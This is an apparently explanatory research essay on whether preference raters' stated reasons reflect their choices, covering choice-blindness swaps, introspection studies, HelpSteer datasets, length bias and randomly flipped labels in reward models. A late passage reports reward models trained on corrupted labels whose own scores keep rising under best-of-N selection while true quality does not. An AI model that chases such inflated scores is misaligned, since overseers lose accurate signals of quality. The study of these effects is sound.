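Wu also used language models to sort the written reasons by which answer they referred to, and then checked the results by hand.

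| What the reason referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| Something in the original answer | 69 | 34.5% |
| Something in the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases in the third row, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page showed a different answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet and ranked its brightness behind only the sun and the moon. The participant did not object, and praised this answer as specific and accurate because of the detail about brightness. That detail was not in the answer the participant had chosen, so it cannot have been the reason for the choice.

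Such clear confabulation occurred in about a fifth of the swaps, far fewer than the 91% that went undetected. In 111 of the undetected swaps, the reason referred to one particular answer, and 62% of those reasons referred to the answer the participant had really chosen. Wu interprets these as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that some people remembered why they had chosen an answer and typed the reason without rereading the page, so they missed the swap but still gave a reason for their own choice.

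The sorting shows which text people were describing, but not what caused them to choose it. Even when a reason refers to the original answer, the participant could correctly remember that the answer went into more detail but be wrong that the detail decided their choice.

### What a missed swap tells us about the choice

Accepting the wrong answer shows that someone remembers their choice poorly or did not monitor what happened to it, but not that they chose carelessly. The participant in the Lucifer example may have had a good reason to pick the first answer, since it at least tried to explain the name, and then forgotten it a moment later.

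Wu's page also made the swap hard to notice, because it did not show the other answer or label the one shown as A or B. As Wu points out, professional labelling software often keeps both answers on the screen. A rater who can see both is much more likely to notice that the wrong one is marked as her choice.

Many of the choices may also have been close. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. People who barely preferred one answer would have little reason to remember which it was, and might be willing to defend either. Wu did not ask participants how strong their preferences were, so we cannot check whether they missed more swaps when the choice was close.

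Other participants may have noticed swaps without saying so. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected; criticising the answer was not enough. To report a swap, participants had to contradict the page in a box meant for something else, and paid workers might prefer to give a reason and move on. Nine people who had reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Including them raises the number who showed some awareness from 11 to 20 of the 50 participants, although the questionnaire itself may have made some of them suspicious.

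In the face experiment, participants seem less likely to have noticed something odd and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. Wu's participants had no such interview.

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the participants in this experiment had already recorded their choices before the swap. In ordinary labelling nobody switches the answers, so a rater's poor memory of her choice does not change the label. It would matter only if the software displayed or stored the wrong choice and relied on the rater to correct it. Wu nevertheless argues that it makes no practical difference whether people fail to notice the swap or stay silent about it, because both produce the same corrupted training data, and goes on to study how swapped labels affect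 reward models.

The result matters more for written reasons. If a person can write a sincere and specific reason for an answer she rejected, then a specific reason does not prove that she chose an answer for that reason. The experiment can show that people justify rejected answers in a labelling task, but it had 50 participants and used short answers, so it cannot give a reliable rate for professional raters.

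### The case for accurate reports

Newell and Shanks reject the common view that an intelligent unconscious mind drives many of our decisions. Part of their argument, as Uhlmann summarises it in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, is that researchers find more awareness when they measure it better. The swap experiments fit this pattern. Interviews raised the number of detections in the face experiment, and the questionnaire raised the number of aware participants in Wu's experiment.

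Several psychologists accept part of Newell and Shanks's criticism but think it goes too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, also doubt that research has established an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Even if Newell and Shanks are right about the larger question, a rater could favour whichever answer they read last without knowing it, because that tendency requires no intelligence.

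More recent experiments give reason to trust some of people's reports about how they chose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes or films. In five studies, people made choices and then described how they thought they had made them. Morris and colleagues used computer models to infer the process from the choices and compared the result with each person's description.

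A simplified version shows how such a comparison can work. Suppose someone chooses between flats that differ in rent and commuting time. If she weighs the two against each other, the log-odds that she chooses flat $A$ over flat $B$ are

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w_1\,(\text{rent advantage of } A) + w_2\,(\text{commute advantage of } A)$$

With enough choices, researchers can estimate the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the advantages are on comparable scales and the estimates are 3 and 1, rent mattered three times as much to her as commuting time, and researchers can check whether she said so. Some people may not weigh every factor, for example by looking only at rent. Morris and colleagues' method allows for different strategies.

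People varied substantially in how accurately they described their own decision process, but many were very accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Morris and colleagues compared each person's report with that person's own choices, so their study is stronger evidence about individuals than the job-application experiment.

This doesn't contradict the stockings experiment, because people may know how they weighed the things they considered and still miss an influence they never considered. For example, a rater could correctly report that she gave more weight to clarity than to detail, without knowing that reading order had affected her. Broukhim and colleagues found that the second reply tended to get a higher score, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to miss that kind of influence.

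The flat example also applies only partly to labelling, because a person can look up the rent but a rater has to work out how accurate an answer is. She may know exactly how much weight she gave to accuracy and still be wrong about how accurate the answer was.

### Which conditions does labelling meet?

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people would accurately report what influenced them when the real influence was easy to notice and plausible as a cause, and when there were few other plausible causes. They also expected people to do better soon after a decision, or when they had learned explicit rules for making it and received feedback. Antony adds in a commentary that the person needs to have had a real reason for the decision.

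| Condition that favours an accurate report | Does preference labelling meet it? |
|---|---|
| The person explains the choice soon after making it | Yes, if the rater writes a reason for each pair before moving on |
| The influence is easy to notice | Yes for length, layout and obvious mistakes, but less so for tone |
| The influence seems a plausible reason | Yes for correctness and clarity, but not for reading order |
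| Few other plausible reasons are available | Rarely, because a rater can call almost any decent answer clear or helpful |
| The person has learned explicit rules and gets feedback | Partly, because many raters have guidelines, but the amount of feedback they receive is often unknown |
| The person had a real reason to prefer one option | Yes when one answer is clearly better, but often not when a rater must choose between near-equals |

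These entries are judgements about typical labelling work, not measurements. They suggest that raters should be most reliable when they point to an obvious mistake in one answer, and least reliable when they give general reasons for slightly preferring one of two good answers.

The effect of guidelines is harder to predict. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported how much weight they gave to different pieces of information. Their reports matched their decisions at least to some extent, which was unusual in the research reviewed. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the match to training, since these professionals had learned what they were supposed to consider and could repeat it.

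A rater who has learned from the guidelines that instruction following comes first may write that the chosen answer followed the instructions better. Her report is accurate if she used that rule to decide, but she could write the same sentence if she chose the tidier answer and then looked for an acceptable reason. Guidelines can therefore make stated reasons more uniform without making them more accurate, unless they also change how raters choose.

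### Why limited effort is hard to report

A rater's explanation could also be incomplete because she cannot list an error she never found. None of the experiments above tested this.

Nisbett and Wilson also argue that people can miss the influence of what they call nonevents. Someone may sense that another person dislikes them mainly because that person never does anything friendly. But the absence of friendly behaviour is hard to call to mind, so they attribute their impression to something that did happen.

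Suppose two answers make ten factual claims each. Answer A has one false claim and a clear layout, while answer B is correct but harder to follow. A rater checks three randomly chosen claims in each answer, so she has a 70% chance of missing the false one. If she misses it, she chooses A and writes that both answers seemed accurate but A was clearer.

The layout did lead the annotator to prefer A, so she is not confabulating when she gives it as her reason. But her choice also depended on her not checking seven claims in A, one of which was false. Had she found the false claim, she would have chosen B. Her reason is true but omits that she left these claims unchecked, which a developer would most want to know.

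A rater who skipped some checks can describe the quality she noticed and the appearance she liked. To say how much her limited effort changed the result, she would need to know what she had missed, which she could learn only by doing those checks.

The argument has limits, because a rater who stopped halfway through an answer or never looked anything up probably knows that she did, and could say so if she were willing. But she cannot know whether this affected her choice. It is also unclear how well people remember smaller omissions, such as a sentence they skimmed or a date they did not check.

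Researchers could test this by asking raters which passages they read and which claims they checked, then comparing the replies with cursor records like those of de Langis and colleagues and with a log of web searches. If the replies matched the records, raters would know more about their own effort than they usually include in their explanations, and it would be worth asking them "What did you check?" as well as "Why did you choose this answer?"

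## Do raters' written reasons match their labels?

Some preference datasets store thousands of written reasons alongside raters' choices, so researchers could check one against the other without running a new experiment. So far, they have produced several counts of what raters mention and one study of whether raters' reasons describe real differences between the answers, but very little on whether the things raters mention influenced their choices.

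Developers collect reasons because one label can fit several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the HelpSteer2 data. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asked the user to rephrase this in English. The other was longer, named the two unfamiliar words and asked what they meant. The rater slightly preferred the longer one, writing that its tone was more open and that the first response was a little snarky. Someone who saw only the label might have credited the extra detail instead.

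Bell and colleagues treat the rater's written reason as the real reason for the choice. It refers to particular words, but people in Wu's swap experiment also wrote specific reasons for answers they had rejected. The preferred response was also longer and came second, and a single choice cannot show whether wording, length or position mattered.

### How the test works

Researchers would first estimate from a rater's choices how much each feature matters to her. This extends the formula for choosing a flat to any number of features:

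$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is how far answer $A$ exceeds answer $B$ on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the feature's weight. They would then count how often her reasons mention each feature. If length has a large weight but she rarely mentions it, and accuracy has a small weight but she mentions it often, her reasons do not seem to match her labels.

A feature's weight and the number of reasons that mention it measure different things. Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 3, so that when only one answer has an error, she rejects that answer about 95% of the time. Only one answer has an error in 10% of her pairs. Length has a much smaller weight but differs in almost every pair. If 60% of her reasons mention accuracy, she may seem to be exaggerating its role. But in many of them she could be saying that both answers are accurate and one is more concise, which is true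 and explains why accuracy did not decide the choice. A fair test would count only the mentions that favour the chosen answer, and compare them pair by pair with $w_k d_k$, the feature's contribution to that choice.

A feature can also affect a rater's label without appearing in her written reasons. She may not know that it affected her, as with reading order, or she may leave it out because she has room for only two sentences.

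The hardest problem is that one feature can stand in for another. Length is easy to measure and completeness is not, so a researcher may include only length. In a simple linear version of the test, with both features on a standard scale and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the estimated weight of length is then

$$\hat{w}_{\text{length}} = w_{\text{length}} + \rho\, w_{\text{completeness}}$$

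Suppose a rater cares only about completeness, with a weight of 1, and the correlation between completeness and length is 0.7. The test gives length a weight of 0.7 because completeness isn't in the formula. If she truthfully writes that she chose the more complete answer, her reason will look made up. A rater who simply likes long answers could write the same sentence, and the test could not distinguish the two raters.

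An experiment could avoid this problem by changing only the feature the rater cited. In the flurk example, researchers could remove the words "in English" from the first response and show the new pair to other raters. If those raters did not prefer the second response, tone would be a plausible explanation for such choices, although this would not prove why the original rater chose it.

### What raters mention

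The most basic check is whether the reason and the label favour the same response. In 7.6% of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference, the rater never stated which response was better. Wang and colleagues read some of these and found that a number of raters had called the responses equal, although the form had made them pick one. In those cases the reason contradicts the label, or at least shows that the preference was forced. Wang and colleagues left out all 7.6% because they needed reasons in a standard format, so their later counts exclude the raters who were most open about seeing no difference.

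They then counted how many of the remaining reasons mentioned each of the five attributes that raters had scored. They did this for 6,618 reasons, one per item, each from a rater who agreed with the combined label. They counted once by searching for keywords, such as "accurate" for correctness or "concise" for verbosity, and once by asking a language model whether each reason discussed the attribute. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper later applied the same keyword list to both datasets.

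| Attribute | HelpSteer2: keywords, first count | HelpSteer2: keywords, later count | HelpSteer2: language model | HelpSteer3: keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |

The first keyword count is far below the language model's, and gaps in the keyword list cannot be the main explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation because the keywords came from the 500 most common words and could miss other ways of making the same point. But the later count used the same list, and verbosity words appeared in 46.5% of reasons instead of 4.0%. The first count is also implausible because an average reason has about four sentences and the coherence list includes "clear", "relevant"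 and "format". It would be strange if only 3.5% of reasons contained any word on that list.

The later paper does not explain the difference. Its count may cover all of the roughly 24,700 usable reasons, but the smaller set is a fairly random quarter of those, so the difference in coverage can't account for a twelvefold gap. The first count probably contains a mistake or measures something other than the share of reasons that contain a keyword, so the 4.0% figure is not good evidence that raters rarely mention length.

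The later keyword count and the language model's count also differ. The keyword count is higher for verbosity because its list includes "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough". A rater who writes that an answer gives a detailed explanation uses a verbosity keyword, but a model asked whether she discussed "verbosity or succinctness" could reasonably say no. So between a quarter and a half of the reasons mention length, depending on whether praise for detail counts. The same ambiguity makes it hard to separate length bias from a preference for fuller answers. For helpfulness, the model's count is higher, because the keyword list has only six words while almost any praise could count as discussing helpfulness.

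Neither count records which response, if either, a mention favoured. "Both responses are correct" and "Response 1 gets the date wrong" count equally as mentions of correctness.

The length of a reason also affects how likely it is to mention verbosity. HelpSteer2-Preference reasons averaged 483 characters, while HelpSteer3-Preference reasons averaged 215 because the later guidelines asked for one or two sentences. The share of reasons containing a verbosity word fell from 46.5% to 31.2%. If those words were spread evenly through the text, the shorter length alone would have lowered the share to about 24%, so the drop isn't evidence that raters had come to care less about length.

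### From mentions to influence

Wang and colleagues treat the counts as evidence of what influenced raters. They call correctness the most influential attribute in the keyword count, and they infer that complexity barely affects preferences from how rarely raters mention it. This assumes that raters mention what influenced them, which is what the test is meant to check.

They also report that only 5.9% of reasons discuss style, meaning qualities such as friendliness, humour or an authoritative tone, and take this as a sign that their guidelines focused raters on substance. But the figure depends on what counts as style. The language model classified 38.0% of reasons as discussing how well written the responses were, 19.7% how concise and 13.5% how well structured. Wang and colleagues put all of these in a separate group of factors close to the official attributes, though many of them are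 surface features or close to it.

Only 0.3% of reasons discussed how authoritative or assertive a response was. We would expect few such reasons if a confident tone makes raters miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests, because a rater who has missed an error writes that the answer is correct. We would also expect few if tone had no effect on these raters.

When Zhang and colleagues read HelpSteer2 pairs on which raters had disagreed, they named verbosity as a possible cause much more often than errors. In the raters' own reasons, however, the language model found correctness far more often than verbosity. The two analyses cover different pairs, so this difference may not reflect the claimed mismatch. Raters tend to agree when an answer contains an obvious error, so disputed pairs should involve fewer errors and more questions of taste.

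### Where the words come from

The annotation process influenced the words raters used in their HelpSteer2-Preference reasons. Raters had just scored both responses on the five attributes before they wrote a reason. The guidelines had also given them a ranked list of criteria, along with example reasons they could imitate.

Bell and colleagues quote a reason that shows the effect. The user had asked the model to act as an explainer. The first response was a question about which topic to explain, and the second added a promise of simple language, examples and a summary. The rater slightly preferred the second and sorted her reasons under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", praising its structured and detailed plan. Another rater could have used the guidelines' vocabulary to justify the opposite choice by calling those promises padding, which raters were instructed to penalise.

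HelpSteer3-Preference controlled the wording of raters' reasons more tightly. Its guidelines told raters to begin with a fixed sentence stating which response was better and by how much, and to avoid vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that". A rater who simply liked an answer's tone therefore had to describe that preference as a property of the answer.

The guidelines also say that length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, though raters may use it to break a tie. Yet nearly a third of the reasons contain a verbosity word, such as "detailed". Some of these raters may have been breaking ties, and others may have used "detailed" to mean complete, which the guidelines allow.

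Instructions may change what raters write. In the coding part of the dataset, raters had instructions to check whether the code had enough comments, and 38.0% of their reasons contained a verbosity word, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions. That is plausible, but the answers about code were also longer, and the instructions may have changed which answers raters chose as well as how they explained their choices. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same pairs to two groups of raters and mention comments in only one group's guidelines. If the reasons differed but the choices did not, the guidelines would have changed only the explanations.

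Many written reasons may not be claims about what caused the rater's choice. Only 53% of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference contain the word "because", and Wang and colleagues found hardly any other causal phrases. A rater who lists an answer's merits is describing the answer, and may not mean that each merit affected her choice. Her description can be true even if one of those merits had no effect.

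### Do reasons match the features that predict choices?

The study that comes closest to the full test uses the Community Alignment dataset. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), users picked their favourite of four responses, and some wrote feedback on that comparison. Movva and colleagues identified features of these responses without looking at the written feedback. Then, for 5,000 comparisons, they asked a language model whether the rater's explanation matched any of the roughly four features on which the two responses differed most.

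Raters' explanations matched the features on which the responses differed in 60.4% of cases. When Movva and colleagues substituted four features on which the responses did not differ, the rate was still 33.3%, because some features are general enough to fit many explanations. If explanations that do not refer to a real difference found by the method match by coincidence at that same rate, then about 41% of all explanations do refer to one, since $0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.333$ is about 0.60. The remaining 59% may still be accurate, because explanations are often brief and 32 features cannot cover everything a person might notice.

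This result shows that many raters describe the responses accurately, but not that they describe their own motives accurately. A feature counts as active when the responses differ on it, whether or not it affected the choice, so an onlooker who had read both responses could also have written a matching explanation. For example, if a rater favoured a response because she read it last, but correctly wrote that it had more practical steps, her explanation would count as a match.

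The claim that raters' reasons do not match their choices is only partly tested, because none of the studies covered here compares how often raters mention each feature with how well that feature predicts their choices. Movva and colleagues have both measures. The least-cited feature matched 32 of the 5,000 explanations and the most-cited matched 866, and their regression estimates the effect of every feature.

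Even that comparison would leave out correctness, because the numerical summaries from which Movva and colleagues derive their features probably do not capture whether an answer is right. Correctness is one of the most common reasons raters give in the HelpSteer data. A test that cannot measure it would find that it has no weight in their labels, which could wrongly suggest that raters only pretend to care about it.

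HelpSteer2-Preference allows a rougher test, because it contains raters' scores as well as their choices. The preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, and by the language model's count most reasons discuss helpfulness. This is only weak evidence that the reasons match the labels, since helpfulness is close to a rating of overall quality. Regressing the preferences on the correctness and verbosity scores would be more informative, but the raters gave those scores just before they chose, so a general liking for one response could have raised all of its scores together.

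In PRISM, participants said what mattered to them and scored the models' replies. Researchers could also use this data to check whether people who say they value factual accuracy give higher scores to accurate replies. PRISM's free-text feedback would be less useful, because each comment covers a whole conversation and isn't tied to a particular reply.

Bell and colleagues compared the principles that PRISM participants wrote down before talking to any model with the reasons in HelpSteer2. The PRISM statements mention tone, fairness and safety much more often, while the HelpSteer2 reasons concentrate on direct and correct answers. However, the two groups are different people, and HelpSteer2 contains no unsafe prompts or responses, so its raters had little occasion to mention safety. Bell and colleagues also point out that people seldom comment on a problem that the model no longer has. The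 comparison therefore doesn't show that people forget their values when they choose.

### Personal habits in explanations

Some of what raters mention may come from their general writing habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained their labels. All four worked on the same items. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most first-person words and hedges such as "might" and "could".

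Chen and colleagues trained a program to tell the four annotators apart. From one label and its explanation, it identified the right person 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it could average over 50 from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Some of this success comes from the labels, because the four also differed in which labels they favoured. But the differences in writing style were real too, since they became much smaller when Chen and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the names among the four explanations of each item.

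This is good evidence of stable habits in four people doing a different task. If preference raters have similar habits, a rater might write "more detailed" in half of her reasons whether or not detail decided those choices. Her reasons could then be consistent without being accurate, just as labels can be consistent without careful reading. She could also write it often because she consistently prefers detail.

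Comparing raters would help to show whether those who praise detail actually prefer it. Community Alignment is well suited to this because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it. If raters who often praise detail also choose the more detailed answer more often than other raters do, their reasons partly reflect their preferences. Otherwise, the praise is probably a habit.

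### Do reasons help to train a reward model?

If reasons contain information that labels lack, a reward model trained on both should judge responses better. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained one version to write a comparison of two responses, in the style of the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons, and then name the better one. They trained another version only to name the better one. They evaluated both on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with a known better response.

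| RewardBench category | Writes a reason first | Names the winner only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (good against bad answers) | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Chat-Hard (great against good answers) | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Average | 88.1 | 90.0 |

The version that wrote reasons scored 1.9 points lower overall, with mathematics and code accounting for 1.5 of those points. The raters' reasons came from general prompts, and the dataset excluded coding questions, so a model that had learned to write about clarity and detail may have done the same when comparing two proofs instead of checking them. On Chat-Hard, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to their data, the version that wrote reasons scored 2.2 points higher, though a difference that small may be chance.

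The HelpSteer3-Preference paper later criticised RewardBench because the better and worse answers to its mathematics items tend to present the final result in different formats. A model could therefore score well in the category that produced most of the gap by recognising the format.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying human explanations. They add that a larger dataset, or one with more structured reasons, could change the result. The form of the training may also matter, because a typical reason is about a hundred words long and the verdict only a few, so most of the training effort goes into imitating the reason.

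Later results suggest that writing before judging is not harmful in itself. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained models to write their own analysis before judging, and rewarded them only for predicting the raters' scores and preferences, not for imitating human reasons. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the one trained from a reasoning model scored 82.7, slightly above the 82.4 of the best ordinary reward model. The one trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for the ordinary reward models, scored only 72.5. So the benefit of writing an analysis first depends heavily on how well the model could already reason.

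None of these scores measures whether the raters were honest or self-aware. A rater may truthfully write that they chose an answer because it is more accurate, but a model that cannot check the facts learns little from that. A reason that wasn't the rater's real one can still be useful for training if it describes what a good answer should have.

A more direct test would be to predict a rater's later choices, first from her earlier choices alone and then from those choices and her written reasons together. If adding the reasons improved the predictions, they would contain information about her preferences that her earlier labels did not.

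### Reasons written by a language model

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that direct preference optimization needed as little as a third of the data when reasons were added to the choices. With the same amount of data, adding reasons improved the trained model's win rate against its starting point by 8–9%. Models trained with reasons were also less prone to long-winded and untruthful answers than models trained on the choices alone.

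However, no rater wrote those reasons. Just and colleagues gave a language model the prompt, the two answers and the choice, and asked it to explain why the winner was better. They then trained the answering model on both the choice and the explanation, with the penalty

$$-\ln P - \gamma \ln Q$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, $Q$ is the probability that it gives to the words of the explanation, and $\gamma$ sets how much the explanation counts.

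These explanations cannot contain anything about the rater's motives beyond what her label already shows. In the notation of information theory, let $S$ be the prompt and answers, $Z$ the choice, $T$ the rater's true reason and $R$ the generated explanation. The model saw only $S$ and $Z$, so

$$I(T;R \mid S,Z) = 0$$

In words, once we know the answers and the choice, we learn nothing more from the explanation about why the rater made that choice. Just and colleagues instead measure $I(Z;R \mid S)$, how much the explanation reveals about the choice. This measure can be high simply because the explanation states which answer won.

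The explanations can still improve training, because they point the model to differences it might otherwise miss. Just and colleagues noticed that when the explanations praised conciseness, the trained model's answers became much shorter. But this makes the explanations a form of teaching by another AI model, so the results are not evidence that raters know why they chose as they did. Nor do the results conflict with those from HelpSteer2-Preference, which used human reasons to train a different kind of model.

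The same limit applies if a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot, says which one she chose and submits the explanation it writes. The explanation would add no information about her, though her label may be genuine. If she also let the chatbot choose, the label would not reflect her judgment either.

HelpSteer3-Preference banned raters from using language models because its developers saw a risk, but the ban alone does not show how many raters complied. None of the studies covered here measures how often preference raters use chatbots to write their reasons, so it is unknown how many of the reasons in these datasets were written by people.

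Style rules could make chatbot-written explanations harder to spot. Chen and colleagues could recognise human writers partly by how often they used the first person and how long their explanations were. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines restricted both, so a rater who follows them will write much like a chatbot.

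## How do shared shortcuts get into reward models?

Most reward models learn only from raters' choices, so a rater's written reason, true or false, usually has no effect on the scores. A shortcut does affect the scores if enough raters share it. There is good evidence that reward models can learn to score formatting highly from very few labels, and that training a language model on a score can exaggerate the features that raise it. It is less clear how much of this comes from raters, because reward models also give higher scores to some features that people do not prefer.

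### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Suppose that one of two equally good answers is longer, and that each rater chooses the longer one 60% of the time. Careful raters would split evenly, so the shared bias, $b$, is 10 percentage points. The share of $n$ independent labels that favour the longer answer will miss 50% by some amount, and the expected square of that amount is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

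where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single label, here $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The second term is random error, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. Its typical size is about 5 points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. The first term does not contain $n$, so the 10-point bias stays the same however many raters the developer hires.

A majority vote makes the bias larger. The chance that at least three of five independent raters choose the longer answer is

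$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} = 0.68$$

| Raters who vote | Majority chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Voting strengthens any tendency that raters share, whether it comes from skill or from a shortcut. If each rater finds the better answer 60% of the time, a majority of 101 raters finds it 98% of the time. The same figures apply when each rater picks the answer favoured by a shortcut 60% of the time.

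Discarding outliers can have a similar effect. Suppose three raters skim a HelpSteer2-Preference item and mark the longer Response 1 as slightly better (−1), while a fourth checks the facts and marks Response 2 as better (2). The dataset's procedure keeps the three closest choices, so it drops the one made by the rater who checked the facts.

Random mistakes also give a reward model less to learn. A slip of the finger has nothing to do with the text of the answer, so it creates no pattern that helps predict other labels. A shared shortcut depends on something in the text, so a reward model that learns the shortcut predicts the labels better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that neural networks often tolerate many random errors in their labels, but ordinary training does not remove errors that all point the same way.

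### How many words offset a better answer?

Suppose the longer answer in the example has 100 extra words. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% rate of choice corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, so 100 extra words are worth 0.41. A quality advantage that would win 70% of choices is worth 0.85. If each extra word counts equally, the number of words that cancels this advantage is

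$$100 \times \frac{0.85}{0.41} \approx 210$$

With 300 extra words, the worse answer would get the higher score, and the model would predict that raters choose it 59% of the time.

Training on majority votes instead of individual labels hardly changes this exchange rate. With five raters, the gap for 100 words rises from 0.41 to 0.77 and the gap for quality from 0.85 to 1.64, so about 214 words cancel the quality advantage. But because all the gaps nearly double, they affect the language model more strongly during later training unless the developer compensates.

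The 60% figure is invented, and real preferences for length are probably much weaker per word. In Scale AI's chat application, users chose an answer 67% of the time when it was very roughly 1,500 words longer. That is a gap of 0.71, or less than 0.05 per 100 words, and at that rate an answer would need about 1,800 extra words to cancel the same advantage. The effect of length may not be linear, though, and the first 100 extra words may matter more than the last 100.

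### What random mistakes do to a reward model

Wu followed the choice-blindness study with an experiment on wrong labels. He randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on each version. One series started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other from Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion. He then tested every reward model on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

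The reward margin, which is the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, fell to half its original size when 16% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer got the higher score, hardly moved at first. Most of the detailed results are for DeBERTa:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in points | Test pairs on which the higher-scoring answer changed | Correlation of score with length |
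|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

Wu finds it worrying that the margin can halve while accuracy barely changes, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this. If careful raters choose an answer with probability $P$, and a share $s$ of the labels is then flipped, the rate in the data becomes

$$P' = s + (1-2s)P$$

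With $P$ at 90% and 16% of labels flipped, $P'$ is 77%, and the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2. The better answer stays ahead until half of the labels are flipped, so a perfectly fitted reward model would have a much smaller gap but the same accuracy. A smaller gap isn't harmful in itself if the answers stay in the same order.

The third column is better evidence of harm. At 10% corruption, the reward model changed its preferred answer on 11% of test pairs, although accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, and the drop in accuracy is only the difference between the two. Random seeds may account for some of these changes, since two models trained on the same labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

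The scores also correlated more strongly with length as more labels were corrupted, at least up to 30% corruption. Random flips weaken the labels' association with length as much as their association with quality, so the formula alone does not explain the increase. The reason may be that length is easier to learn than quality, so a model can still learn it from noisier labels.

When 50% of the labels are flipped at random, the ordinary correlation between score and length drops to 0.15, but the scores have also bunched up around zero. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, is 0.39. Wu compares this with the 0.16 for clean labels, but they are different measures, so they do not show how much the reliance on length grew. At this level of flipping, the longer answer wins half the time on average, so the labels contain no preference for length. The reward model's tendency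 to score longer answers higher must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the language model it started as.

### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest score margins left most of the signal intact, but flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's preferred answer changed on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin flips and on 40% after the small-margin flips. The 40% figure is close to the effect of flipping half of all labels at random.

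This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair carries the larger penalty and should pull harder on the scores.

Wu explains the result by arguing that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. That is plausible when the labels are right, because the penalty on a clear pair is already small, but the result needs repeating on other datasets.

It matters because raters are probably most likely to mislabel close pairs. Wu's evidence for this comes from AI judges, which accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their original preference was weak.

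### Does a worse reward model choose worse answers?

Wu tested this with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each corrupted reward model pick one, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. Picking with the model trained on unflipped labels raised that score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%, no better than picking an answer at random.

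The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with $N$, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. Some rise is automatic, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two, even if the numbers are random. But a developer who watched only those scores would see what looked like steady progress. The judge was another of Wu's reward models, so the test shows only that the corrupted models' scores stopped agreeing with the clean model's. Nobody checked whether people would have liked the answers less.

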